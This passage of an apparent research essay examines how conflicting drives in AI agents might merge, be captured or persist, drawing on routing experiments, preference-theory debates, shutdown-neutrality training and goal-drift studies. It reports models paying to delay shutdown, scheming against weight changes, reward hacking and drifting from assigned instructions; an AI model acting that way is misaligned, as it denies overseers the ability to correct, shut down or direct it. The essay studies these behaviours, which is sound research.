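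But an expert that specialises in a subject can still serve different goals. A chemistry expert can help a model write an honest answer or a convincing false one. In the delivery robot, an expert that recognises doors would serve both the speed drive and the caution drive. The neuron results also suggest that a drive, if there is one, may not have experts of its own, just as the targets in the key-collecting game had no channels of their own. The router could then change the balance between drives only indirectly, because activating an expert would also activate neurons that serve other drives.

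### Changing only the route

Athmaram and colleagues tested whether changing the routing alone changes what a model writes. They added 8 to the scores of chosen experts in the middle layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, without directly editing the hidden state. In the four-expert example, adding 8 would raise expert D's score from −1 to 7 and give it 99% of the weight.

Pushing the colon in a piece of Python code onto the expert path for clock times raised the share of digits in the model's continuation from 9% to 79%. A random path lowered it to 2%. So routing alone can change behaviour, at least when the change concerns the form of the text.

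However, one continuation was 188108824081, which is not a time of day. If the path had given the model the goal of writing the time, the model should have written something like 14:30. The path pushed the model toward digits, but this looks more like a habit than a goal.

Paths for topics had a weaker effect. They made words about the topic more likely but did not change what the model wrote about. A path built from Chinese words about religion made English religious words about seven times as likely as a random path did, but their total probability was still below 1%. A path for money made words about money more likely, but they did not become more common in the text.

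The intervention was also unusually strong, giving the chosen expert about 96% of the weight in a layer, compared with about 42% for a top expert in normal use. When the researchers removed one expert that the model had selected by itself, they found no reliable loss specific to that expert's topic. Other experts may have compensated, or the removed expert may not have mattered much.

None of these studies set two goals against each other, so we don't know whether routing changes when goals conflict. *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Bai, Tong and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It studies experts that specialise in keeping an answer faithful to a supplied text, which may contradict what the model learned in training. But a model can rely on either the text or its memory to answer correctly, so choosing between them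 need not mean choosing between goals.

### From one token to the next

A goal has to last for more than one token. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that a model's routing while it reads a prompt doesn't predict its routing while it writes the reply. In the later layers of GPT-OSS-20B, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts, but the patterns diverged once the model began to answer the question. Wang, Xu and colleagues measured routing only at the last token of each question, so the standing committee of experts they reported may not persist during an answer.

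Behaviour can also stay consistent without consistent routing. When Athmaram and colleagues changed the route for only the first token after the colon, the share of digits rose from about 9% to 21%. Changing it for the first four tokens raised the share to 60%. The digits the model had already written made further digits more likely. Similarly, in Jaipersaud and Creager's experiments, an inserted answer largely determined which tool the model called next. A brief change in routing might therefore start a course of action that continues because of the text already written. This would be a weaker role for routing than continuously deciding between goals.

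### An experiment with two known drives

The question would be easier to settle in a small model whose drives researchers had trained themselves. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) studies routing at small scale and considers training data with known divisions, such as separate languages or genres. Researchers could instead divide the data by goal, training a mixture-of-experts model to plan paths for the delivery robot on some examples where only speed matters and others where only safety does. Both sets would need the same buildings and vocabulary, so that experts couldn't specialise by subject.

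The researchers would then give the model conflicts, such as an urgent parcel and a crowded corridor, along with versions that differ by one word and contain no conflict. If the routing changed only in the conflicts, they could record the selected experts and their weights when the robot takes the detour, then impose them on a case where it would otherwise drive at full speed. They should also hold the routing fixed while making the parcel more urgent.

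| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The imposed routing makes the robot take the detour, and urgency no longer matters when the routing is fixed | The router decides between the drives |
| The robot moves to walking pace when experts from both drives share the weight | The experts carry the drives and the layer adds them |
| The imposed routing has no more effect than routing from an unrelated case | Another part of the network settles the conflict |

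Researchers would still need to check the first result with new wording and new kinds of danger. If the experts serve caution rather than merely promote the word "detour", they should make the robot more careful around a wet floor as well as a crowd, and keep it careful over a whole journey. Even then, the result might not hold for large language models, which learn from data that nobody has divided by goal. Researchers could repeat the routing swaps in these models with conflicts like Jaipersaud and Creager's, adding a compromise option to each.

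## Whether drives would trade their vetoes away

A veto rule can leave a system stuck even when its drives could all do better. Drives that can make deals might then give up some vetoes in return for others, which would fill gaps in the system's preferences. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell explain what was wrong with the veto model and argue that such deals end in a single utility function.

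### The pizza contract

John and David share a pizza, and each can veto a swap. These are their utilities:

| Pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. If both gave up their vetoes, some mushroom pizzas would become anchovy and some anchovy pizzas would become pepperoni. When the two swaps are equally common, the number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, and pepperoni pizzas replace mushroom ones overall.

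But one kind of offer may come up more often. Suppose that over 100 evenings, with at most one offer each evening, John and David can swap mushroom for anchovy on 20 evenings and anchovy for pepperoni on 60. If both gave up their vetoes, John would gain 60 × 2 − 20 × 1 = 100, but David would lose 60 × 1 − 20 × 2 = 20, so David wouldn't agree to give up his veto.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a random draw when the contract is signed. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with a probability of one third. The expected number of swaps from anchovy to pepperoni falls to 20, the same as the number from mushroom to anchovy. John and David now each expect to gain 20.

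These terms maximise a weighted sum in which David's utility counts twice as much as John's. Cheese then scores 0, mushroom 4, pepperoni and anchovy 7 each, and sausage 12. A single agent with this utility function would always swap mushroom for anchovy, and it could choose at random between anchovy and pepperoni because they tie.

The delivery robot's drives could make a similar deal. On some days, the speed drive lets the robot switch from ordinary full speed (worth 10 to speed and 0 to caution) to walking pace (worth 6 to each). On an equal number of days, the caution drive lets it switch from walking pace to improved full speed (worth 11 to speed and 1 to caution). Over each pair of days, the speed drive loses 4 and gains 5, and the caution drive gains 6 and loses 5, so each gains 1 overall.

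### Strong incompleteness

The contract argument applies to what Wentworth and Lorell call strongly incomplete preferences. A system has them if it prefers some option B to another option A but has no preference between a third option C and either of them. In the pizza example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. The small-bonus test for vetoes checks for the same pattern, in which an option and a slightly better version of it are both unranked against a third.

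For any such trio, *Why Not Subagents?* claims that some contract makes B more common and A less common while leaving C as common as before. C becomes more common when the parties allow more swaps from A to C, and less common when they allow more swaps from C to B. The parties can therefore always allow one kind of swap and adjust the probability of allowing the other until the two effects cancel.

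Each contract ranks at least one pair of options that had been unranked. A finite set of options has finitely many pairs, so the parties eventually run out of trios to trade over. The remaining options then fall into tiers. The system has no preference within a tier and prefers any option in a higher tier to any option in a lower one, so numbering the tiers gives a utility function. For example, if David keeps his veto after the draw, anchovy and pepperoni share a tier above mushroom.

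The argument has several other conditions:

- The system accepts a swap if and only if it prefers what it would get.
- Both kinds of swap have to come up, or there is nothing to exchange.
- The parties agree about how likely each offer is. If they don't, no probabilities may suit both, although bets or insurance might help.
- They look ahead when they sign the contract but ignore future offers when they trade.

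The last condition looks odd, since a party able to plan a contract should also be able to plan its trades. If the parties always look ahead, the value of a pizza changes over time. A mushroom pizza that they hope to trade to a vegetarian for a sausage one loses value as the time left to trade runs out. The contract would then have to specify a policy instead of a fixed ranking.

Wentworth and Lorell also suggest that a designer, evolution, or gradient descent could choose the preferences in advance for parties that never look ahead. Drives in a neural network could therefore lose their vetoes in training even if they can't negotiate. But gradient descent increases reward, not the drives' own utilities, so it pushes against a veto only where the veto reduces reward.

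### A money pump for unranked options

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that any theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk choosing a strategy that is worse than another available one. People often cite such "coherence theorems" to support the claim that capable agents have complete preferences. Under the standard theorem, an agent maximises expected utility if it satisfies certain axioms, including completeness. Showing that an agent should satisfy those axioms requires a further argument, such as a money pump, and Thornley points out that money-pump arguments rely on assumptions that may be false.

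The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has developed money-pump arguments against incomplete preferences. One has the same structure as the robot's two aimless switches in the discussion of vetoes. The robot switched from improved full speed to walking pace and then to ordinary full speed, which left both drives worse off.

Unlike the stamp collector, whose preferences compel her to trade, the robot could stop at any point. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences can never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The robot is unexploitable, but to be opportunistic it needs a rule for choosing between unranked options.

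### Petersen's choice rule

Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans. At each decision, the agent takes three steps:

1. It drops every plan that it ranks below another available plan, and any plan that it finds exactly as good as a dropped one.
2. Among the plans left, it drops any that it ranked below another plan at an earlier decision.
3. It picks any remaining plan.

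Step 1 comes from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which argues that rationality doesn't require complete preferences. The table applies the rule to the robot's money pump and names each plan by its final route.

| Decision | Available plans | Left after step 1 | Left after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep improved full speed or switch to walking pace | Improved full speed, walking pace, ordinary full speed | Improved full speed, walking pace | Improved full speed, walking pace |
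| Keep walking pace or switch to ordinary full speed | Walking pace, ordinary full speed | Walking pace, ordinary full speed | Walking pace |

The robot never ends up with ordinary full speed, because it could have kept the improved route. A robot that started at walking pace and never had the improved route could choose either option at the second decision. Under this rule, then, an agent's choice depends on what it has already given up.

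The rule can also secure the pizza contract's gain without a contract. Suppose an agent with John and David's combined preferences has a mushroom pizza and knows that it can swap it for anchovy, then swap that for pepperoni. Keeping the mushroom pizza is worse than ending with pepperoni, so the agent rules out keeping it and accepts the anchovy. It still doesn't rank anchovy against pepperoni, so it may keep the anchovy or go on to pepperoni.

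Petersen proves that an agent following the rule never chooses a plan that it ranks below another available one, even when it is uncertain what will happen. For an agent that simply replans at each decision, Petersen assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Petersen doesn't need that assumption if the agent predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them.

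Petersen shows that repeated choices don't gradually fill the gaps when an agent discovers unexpected decisions but no new options. New options can fill some gaps, but only up to a limit. Suppose an agent can rank the routes within each of three districts but can't compare routes in different districts. However many routes it discovers, the best route in each district remains a permissible choice.

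In the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that an agent following the rule still completes its preferences, only at the start, because once it has picked a plan it behaves as if it preferred that plan to the alternatives. Petersen replied with the example of an agent that prefers A+ to A and can't compare either with B. Offered all three, it might pick B today and A+ tomorrow, so it can't have a fixed preference for B.

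The objection is about a single run, in which an agent that sticks to its plan may be as predictable as one with complete preferences, while the reply is about repeated runs, in which the gap in its preferences shows up as varying choices. So a language model that starts each conversation afresh could have a gap that is visible only across conversations.

### Where the arguments part

The contract argument is most natural if the drives are themselves agents. Petersen's results concern a single agent whose ranking has gaps, and such an agent needn't have parts that could make a contract. Wentworth replied that if imaginary members would make a deal, the agent as a whole should commit itself to the same behaviour, though he said he had never worked through the mathematics. Petersen asked for an example of a commitment that the agent would strictly prefer to following the rule, and argued that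 the proofs rule one out.

They also disagree about what follows from a missed gain. Both accounts treat refusing every swap over the 100 evenings as a mistake, because the contract gives both John and David more in expectation. Wentworth and Lorell's remedy is to complete the preferences. An agent following Petersen's rule can instead adopt any policy, provided no other policy is better for both John and David. One such policy gives David 40 and leaves John 20 worse off. John would never sign a contract on those terms, so a single agent with gaps in its preferences can behave differently from a committee of bargainers.

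Even if missing a gain is irrational, a trained network could go on missing gains that neither its training nor its own planning leads it to notice. *There are no coherence theorems* distinguishes the claim that rationality requires an axiom from the claim that advanced AI systems will satisfy it.

The contract also needs a way to bind the parties after the draw. If David has to give up his veto, he can expect to lose 20 compared with having no deal, and if he keeps it, John can expect to lose 20. Either way, the one who loses would do better to go back to vetoing. Petersen's rule requires less of an agent, which has to remember the better plans it gave up but never has to choose something it currently ranks below an available alternative.

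The philosopher Edward McClennen's resolute choice is a stronger kind of commitment, in which an agent makes a plan and carries it out even if it would later prefer something else. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) calls the psychological feasibility of resolute choice a fundamental problem. The paper treats the agent at each decision as a separate self. These selves cooperate by ruling out certain decisions or by following earlier selves' recommendations, possibly only to a limited extent.

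The maze network has no memory, so it could take its earlier choices into account only if the image of the maze revealed them. A language model could write a commitment into its transcript. In Jaipersaud and Creager's experiments, an answer inserted into the transcript largely determined the model's next action, which suggests that such a commitment might hold for at least one step.

### Agents trained to choose at random

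*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they don't resist shutdown. Such an agent would have preferences only between runs of the same length. It would care how well it did its work in the time available, but have no preference about when people shut it down. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each run length is.

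Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents this way by reducing the reward for repeatedly choosing the same length. Suppose each time an agent chooses a length, the reward for choosing that length again is multiplied by 0.9. If the agent has chosen the long run three times and the short run once, the long run earns 0.81 times as much as the short one for equally good work. The agent can't tell the rounds apart, so it can't alternate, and it does best by choosing at random.

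The researchers first tested agents in small grid worlds, where they could collect coins and press a button to delay shutdown. They scored neutrality from 0, for always choosing the same episode length, to 1, for choosing each length equally often. In worlds the agents had not seen before, agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0, and agents trained with the new reward scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the training method. The agents with the new reward also collected a larger share of the coins available for their chosen length, 74% against 67% and 64%. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the results as near-optimal, which overstates these scores.

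A typical question gives a language model four options. Two lead to shutdown after 50,000 steps, with work that scores 5 or 3, and two lead to shutdown after 100,000 steps, with work that scores 9 or 7. The model should choose the 5 and the 9 equally often and never choose the lower-scoring work at either shutdown time. The first version of the study reported near-maximum neutrality between the two shutdown times. In October 2026, the researchers announced that the order of the options had caused part of this result, and reran the experiments with larger models and randomised orders.

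The updated *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports neutrality of 0.65 to 0.88 across four models, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 after ordinary fine-tuning. A fair coin would score only about 0.90, because the researchers estimated neutrality from eight answers per question. Most of the randomness remained when the order of the options was fixed, and the models almost always chose the better work for a given length.

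This randomness could also come from an agent with complete preferences. If the agent valued only its score as a share of the best possible score for the length it chose, 5 out of 5 and 9 out of 9 would tie, and it would choose between them at random. Its ranking would, however, depend on which options are available.

A harder test is whether a model will accept doing worse work to delay shutdown. In one example, the model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, in which case its work scores 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, in which case its work scores 9. It can change these chances to 25% and 75%, but the scores then fall to 1 and 7. The change raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, although the work is worse whenever shutdown comes. Wentworth suggested viewing such an agent as a committee with one member for each shutdown time. If each member cared only about the score at its own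 shutdown time, both would veto the change.

| Model | Pays after ordinary fine-tuning | Pays after neutrality training | Pays for a small gain after ordinary fine-tuning | Pays for a small gain after neutrality training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

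Neutrality training made all four models less willing to pay, but they still paid in about two thirds or more of their answers in the main test. Training them to choose at random between run lengths therefore produced only part of the behaviour that Thornley's theorem implies.

General randomness doesn't fully explain the change. It should push the rates toward 50%, but the rates for Qwen3-14B and Granite 4.2 8B fell slightly below that when the gains were small. In addition, all four models still influenced shutdown at least 94% of the time when doing so improved their work without making it worse at either shutdown time.

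The study reports no test of whether the lack of preference survives further training. It may not, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions reduced Qwen3-14B's neutrality from 0.23 to 0.03. This shows that a reward favouring higher-scoring long runs can remove existing randomness. However, that randomness didn't come from neutrality training, which might produce a more durable lack of preference.

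Researchers could continue training some of the neutral models on tasks of fixed length and others on tasks where longer runs earn more. If neutrality survived the fixed-length tasks but disappeared in the others, that would suggest it lasts only while nothing rewards the model for losing it. If it disappeared in both, even training that didn't involve the choice of run length would be enough to remove it.

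## Compromise, capture or lasting division

Further training can change an agent's drives. An agent that can examine its own values might also change its drives itself, by working out how to settle their conflicts and then influencing its training data. The conflicts could end in compromise, where one broader value replaces the drives; in capture, where one drive determines what the whole agent does; or in lasting division, where the drives persist together.

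| End state | What happens to the drives | The robot at the busy corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise | They merge into a broader value | Walking pace, worth 6 to each drive |
| Capture | One decides everything | Full speed or the detour, worth 10 to one drive and 0 to the other |
| Division | Both remain | Walking pace while a bargain holds, or different routes at different times |

If a robot always travels at walking pace, its drives may have merged, or there may be a bargain between them. The difference appears when circumstances change, because a bargain lasts only while it satisfies each drive better than breaking it would.

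### A few values in place of many

In *Value systematization*, Ngo describes how an agent could come to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His clearest human example is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with a concern for welfare. People often look for principles behind their morals but rarely behind their taste in food. An AI that valued obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions. One that valued emotional connections with people, or appearing trustworthy, might come to value influence over them.

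Gradient descent could provide part of the balance that Ngo expects between simplifying values and preserving them. It tends to find simple solutions, but it also moves in small steps, so a network's values should change slowly by default.

Suppose the delivery robot comes to treat speed and caution as means to a single goal, delivering as many parcels as possible in the long run. At full speed it delivers 20 parcels a day, but repairs after collisions reduce that by 10 on average. At walking pace it delivers 14 and loses 2, and on the detour it delivers 10 and loses none. The net figures are 10, 12 and 10, twice the equally weighted sums of 5, 6 and 5, so the robot still chooses walking pace. Then staff fit a bumper that halves the damage to the robot but doesn't protect the people it hits. The net figures become 15, 13 and 10, and the robot switches to full speed. The bumper would not have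 changed the routes' scores under the original caution drive, which favoured keeping clear of people.

So a merger that looks like a compromise in familiar situations can leave one of the original drives with no influence in new ones. Ngo gives the example of a person who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, and then lies whenever lying is useful. He also describes an opposite process, value concretization, in which values become narrower. An AI that values resources might end up valuing only money if money is the only resource it encounters in later training. The two processes can work together. Once most of an agent's values have merged, a leftover value adds a lot of complexity for its size, so the agent may lose it.

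In the discussion under the post, a reader asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to value W instead. The reader argued that W might be a shortcut for quick decisions, but the agent would keep checking it against X, Y and Z. Ngo answered that separate values often don't determine what to do when they conflict, and that a capable mind would probably notice and correct this. The reader replied that an agent can add the values up. Ngo said this doesn't describe people who follow moral rules, because their rules often support conflicting answers. For example, they may approve of pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley and disapprove of pushing someone onto the tracks, while also believing that using a lever is morally no different from using one's hands.

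A robot whose drives already score every option doesn't need to merge them, because a weighted sum settles each conflict. Ngo's mechanism matters more when the drives don't clearly rank the options, for example if a corridor is full of other robots and training never settled whether caution applies to them. Ngo agrees that the whole idea is speculative.

### How one drive takes over

A drive can gain nearly all the weight by forecasting slightly better than its rival, as shown earlier. It can also gain weight because the agent's own choices keep rewarding it. Suppose each drive's strength grows by a tenth of its score on every trip, and its weight is its share of the total strength. If the speed drive starts with a strength of 55 and the caution drive with 45, the robot goes at walking pace and both gain 0.6 per trip. After 100 trips, the speed drive's share falls from 55% to about 52%. If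 they start at 62 and 38, the robot goes at full speed and only the speed drive gains, so its share reaches 90% after 280 trips.

In this example, a compromise is stable if the weights start close enough together, and otherwise one drive takes over. The dominant drive also determines what the robot experiences, which adds to its advantage. A robot that always moves at full speed never learns how people react to a slow one, so the caution drive has little chance to improve its forecasts. But the example assumes that training strengthens each drive according to that drive's own score. A single shared reward would also count near misses against the speed drive.

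The reader who objected to Ngo's account suggested another way for a drive to disappear. If the other drives always outweigh it, the agent can save computation by deleting it, and its behavior doesn't change at first. With a speed weight of 0.7, full speed beats walking pace at the busy corridor by 7 to 6, so the caution drive makes no difference there. On a new route where walking pace scores 9 on speed and 6 on caution, and full speed still scores 10 and 0, walking pace would win by 8.1 to 7, but a robot that had deleted its caution drive would choose full speed.

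An early advantage can also protect a weak drive. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo suggests that even "dumb" subagents that secured significant influence early enough could keep it after the agent's other parts had become much more intelligent. He compares them to his childhood goals, which still affect what he does.

### Why drives might stay apart

Drives can remain separate if few situations activate them together. The reward-hacking model that behaved well in chats and badly in agentic tasks may be an example. If that pattern came from two drives, the model's chat-like safety training did not force them to combine into a common policy. Such a division can last until a situation activates both drives, or until training penalises the difference in behaviour between settings.

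Drives that do meet might keep a bargain because breaking it would cost them later. Suppose the speed and caution drives agree on walking pace, worth 6 a day to each. If the speed drive breaks the agreement, it gets 10 that day, a gain of 4. From then on a coin toss decides each day's route, which is worth 5 to it on average, so it loses 1 a day. If the drive values each day at *γ* times the day before, its total loss is

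*γ* + *γ*² + *γ*³ + … = *γ*/(1 − *γ*)

This is at least 4 when *γ* is 0.8 or more. A more short-sighted drive would break the agreement. But if one breach ended four such bargains, each worth 1 a day, keeping them would be worthwhile whenever *γ* is 0.5 or more.

Ngo argues that greater intelligence makes more of these bargains possible, and that old ones become easier to keep as an agent gains resources. He compares such an agent to the United States, which began as a coalition of states and has balanced their rights against central power ever since. The argument applies only to drives that can notice a breach and respond to it, which a simple person detector can't do. A more intelligent speed drive might also find ways to break the agreement without the caution drive detecting it.

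A critic of Ngo raised a different problem, that bargaining drives might choose a leader at random. He considered Nash bargaining, which picks the option with the highest product of the parties' gains over no deal. If no deal is worth 0 to each drive, full speed and the detour both score 10 × 0 = 0, a coin toss between them scores 5 × 5 = 25, and walking pace scores 6 × 6 = 36. The agent therefore prefers the coin toss to either of its outcomes, which no expected-utility maximiser can do. The critic thought such a coalition would be unstable because its members could draw lots for a leader, and the winner could then run the whole agent as an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

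Ngo replied that choosing a random leader is very far from the Pareto frontier. In the robot's case, the draw would give each drive 5 on average, while walking pace would give each 6. He conceded that coalitions can collapse, as countries sometimes fall into dictatorship, but argued that countries that become dictatorships tend to lose out to those that don't.

How far the draw is from the frontier depends on the available compromises. If walking pace were worth only 4 to each drive, no option in the example would be better for both drives than the draw. The outcome also depends on how often the drives draw. A new draw each morning would leave the robot divided between two leaders, while a single permanent draw would mean capture, even though both drives had agreed to it.

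### Whether capable agents must maximise expected utility

The money pumps and missed gains of the previous section are one reason to expect capable agents to end up with a single utility function. Ngo's critic added an argument from selection. The Portuguese man o' war is a colony of specialised organisms, but it behaves so much like one animal that people mistake it for a jellyfish. He expects strong optimisation pressure to likewise turn an agent's subagents into parts of a machine with one purpose.

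Ngo accepts that the two kinds of agent become alike at the limit of optimality, but thinks that limit is far away. The chess program Stockfish can ignore rules of thumb because it calculates so many lines of play. An agent that can't plan that precisely about the real world benefits from a part that judges a clever plan likely to fail, even if that part can't follow the plan's reasoning. This is a good argument for keeping different sources of judgement, but a weaker one for keeping different goals, because the robot could use several forecasts of whether the corridor will clear and still have one utility function.

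In *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options* (2024), Anna Salamon asks more broadly whether every sufficiently intelligent mind ends up as a VNM-agent. A VNM-agent, named after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function never changes. Salamon notes that language models sometimes scheme to prevent changes to their weights, as such an agent might. This could be evidence that all such minds end up that way, or the models could be imitating what people have written about AI. She suspects that a mind could grow into any of several stable forms, each of which reinforces itself once the mind takes it as a model.

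Her tentative example is an economy. Suppose the speed drive again has 12 units of money and the caution drive has 8, so the speed drive would win the auction for the corridor. If there is a chance the lift will break down, the speed drive might spend 5 units preparing for it. If the lift then works normally, the speed drive has only 7 units left and the caution drive wins. So the robot's behavior when the lift works depends on how likely a breakdown seemed beforehand. This violates the axiom that mixing the same third lottery into two options shouldn't change which one an agent prefers.

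Salamon says she knows of no mathematics showing how an economy could protect itself from thieves or invaders. She knows of none showing how an expected-utility maximiser could avoid "mind cancers", in which new goals take over parts of its processor, either. If that can happen, having a single utility function wouldn't prevent capture by a new drive.

A commenter on her post doubts the hypothesis that if an agent cares even slightly about the distant future, that concern will overwhelm its other values as it reflects. One possible reason is that future outcomes are easier to define than virtue. He argued that an agent that cares about virtue would normally reject any plan to stop caring about it. But he thought that agents concerned only with the distant future would outcompete the rest, other things being equal, because they would have more effect on that future. Salamon was unsure. An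 agent that wanted only to map one branch of mathematics might do best by creating researchers who love mathematics in general, because supervising them closely would take a lot of resources. Even a mind with one goal might therefore fill its surroundings with minds unlike itself.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

These arguments leave open which way AI systems are heading. Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models make fewer circular choices suggests a trend toward one ranking of outcomes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked instead at how models fail. They did the research through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They usually ran each question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

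error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance as a share of squared bias plus variance. In the coding tasks, the target is for the program to pass every test. If a model passes a given test in 20% of its runs, the squared bias is 0.64 and the variance is 0.16, so the error-incoherence is 0.2. If it passes in 80%, the squared bias falls to 0.04, the variance is still 0.16, and the error-incoherence is 0.8. For a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so improving on that test raises a model's error-incoherence whatever its goals are.

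Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. On science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, errors were more inconsistent when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Questions that take longer to answer are also harder, so they compared longer and shorter runs on the same question. The longer runs were still more inconsistent, though about as accurate.

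Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were just as inconsistent or more so, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps.

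*The Hot Mess of AI* concludes that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would count against capture by a harmful drive, but the paper's experiments are weak support for it. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM objects that the paper's technical sense of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary one, and that no result from the experiments could have justified conclusions about future alignment. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment, which groups questions by length of reasoning, also fits other conclusions. Comparing runs on the same question answers part of this objection, but a model may reason longer on a particular run because it is already confused.

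*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure mixes failures with different causes. Suppose the robot's target is walking pace, scored as 0, with full speed scored as 1 and the detour as −1. A robot that chooses one drive by lot each morning to lead averages 0, so all its error is variance, even though one drive has complete control each day. A robot with a single goal and unreliable steering could get the same score. A robot that always goes at full speed has only bias, whether its speed drive has taken over or it has misjudged the width of the corridor. To detect capture, researchers would have to check whether the actions within each run serve the same end.

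Hägele and colleagues also say that their tasks probably had no serious flaws in what training rewarded. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they worry that consistent error would come to dominate as models improve.

### Goal drift over long runs

Studies of goal drift track what an agent pursues over a single long run. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal, which is a form of capture. In one of its cases, an agent that checks answers puts too much weight on accepting only those that are beyond doubt.

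*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports the clearest example of a gradual takeover. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues gave three coding agents 12 requests in a row, with an instruction that favoured one value over another, such as efficiency over security. Comments in the code argued for the other value. GPT-5 mini followed the efficiency instruction in all ten runs at the start, but broke it in all ten by the ninth request. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke it. Across the experiments, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 were much more likely to break instructions that opposed security or privacy than instructions that protected them.

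This looks like a trained drive overpowering an assigned goal, but an agent that wanted only to serve the company might also reasonably change course after reading the comments, since some claimed that auditors had found serious violations. A weighted sum of the drives would fit too, if each new comment added weight to security. The tasks forced a choice between two actions, so they couldn't reveal a compromise.

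Other studies found little gradual change. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined 57 long coding sessions and found that a model could depart from its usual assistant manner by the earliest point measured, then stay that way. This fits an agent that responds to its setting better than it fits a drive slowly gaining strength. In the simulated conversations of *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), 1.9% of the characters played by GPT-4o and 6.4% of those played by Gemma-4-E4B changed their values by the strict measure. Those values came from assigned roles, so their stability is weak evidence about the models' own drives.

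An agent can also drift without any conflict between drives. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes losing track of what a goal refers to from losing the goal itself. A robot that forgot which parcel was urgent would slow down even if its speed drive had not weakened.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, ran stock-trading experiments in which an agent could compromise by dividing its money between profitable and low-emission companies. They told four models to pursue one goal and sent them messages that favoured the other. They measured drift as the fall in the share of the budget that went to the assigned goal, compared with a run without those messages, so a fall from 80% to 60% scored 0.2. With a plain instruction, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more forceful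 instruction reduced drift in every model.

In a harder version, the agents first pursued profit as a temporary means, then had to return to cutting emissions. Longer first phases led to more drift. Asked at the end what their goal was, they sometimes described a mixture of profit and emissions cuts, which resembles a compromise. But imitation of earlier behaviour may explain much of the drift. Replacing the first phase with one long meaningless message caused little drift, while filling it with examples of nonsensical replies caused more. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

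*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models showed almost no drift over 30 steps under pressure. But when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, several continued its behaviour, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal. The drift came from another model's transcript, so it can't have been caused by a drive gaining strength inside the model that continued it.

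Menon and colleagues also had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then edited the original instruction to make low emissions the goal for 10 more. Mixtures of the two goals were "exceedingly rare". Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to the old goal, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually adopted the new one. This resembles capture more than compromise, but the instructions named a single goal, so a model that mixed the two would have disobeyed them. A conflict between two trained drives could end differently.

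When the goal changed from low emissions to profit, several models put new money into profitable companies but kept the low-emission shares they already owned, although the instructions told them to use the whole budget. Arike and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their agents, which more often failed to sell the wrong shares than bought them, and suggested that language models may share people's tendency to treat failing to act as less serious than acting. If so, one goal and a reluctance to sell would be enough to explain the divided portfolio, without a lasting division in which the old goal still governs the old holdings.
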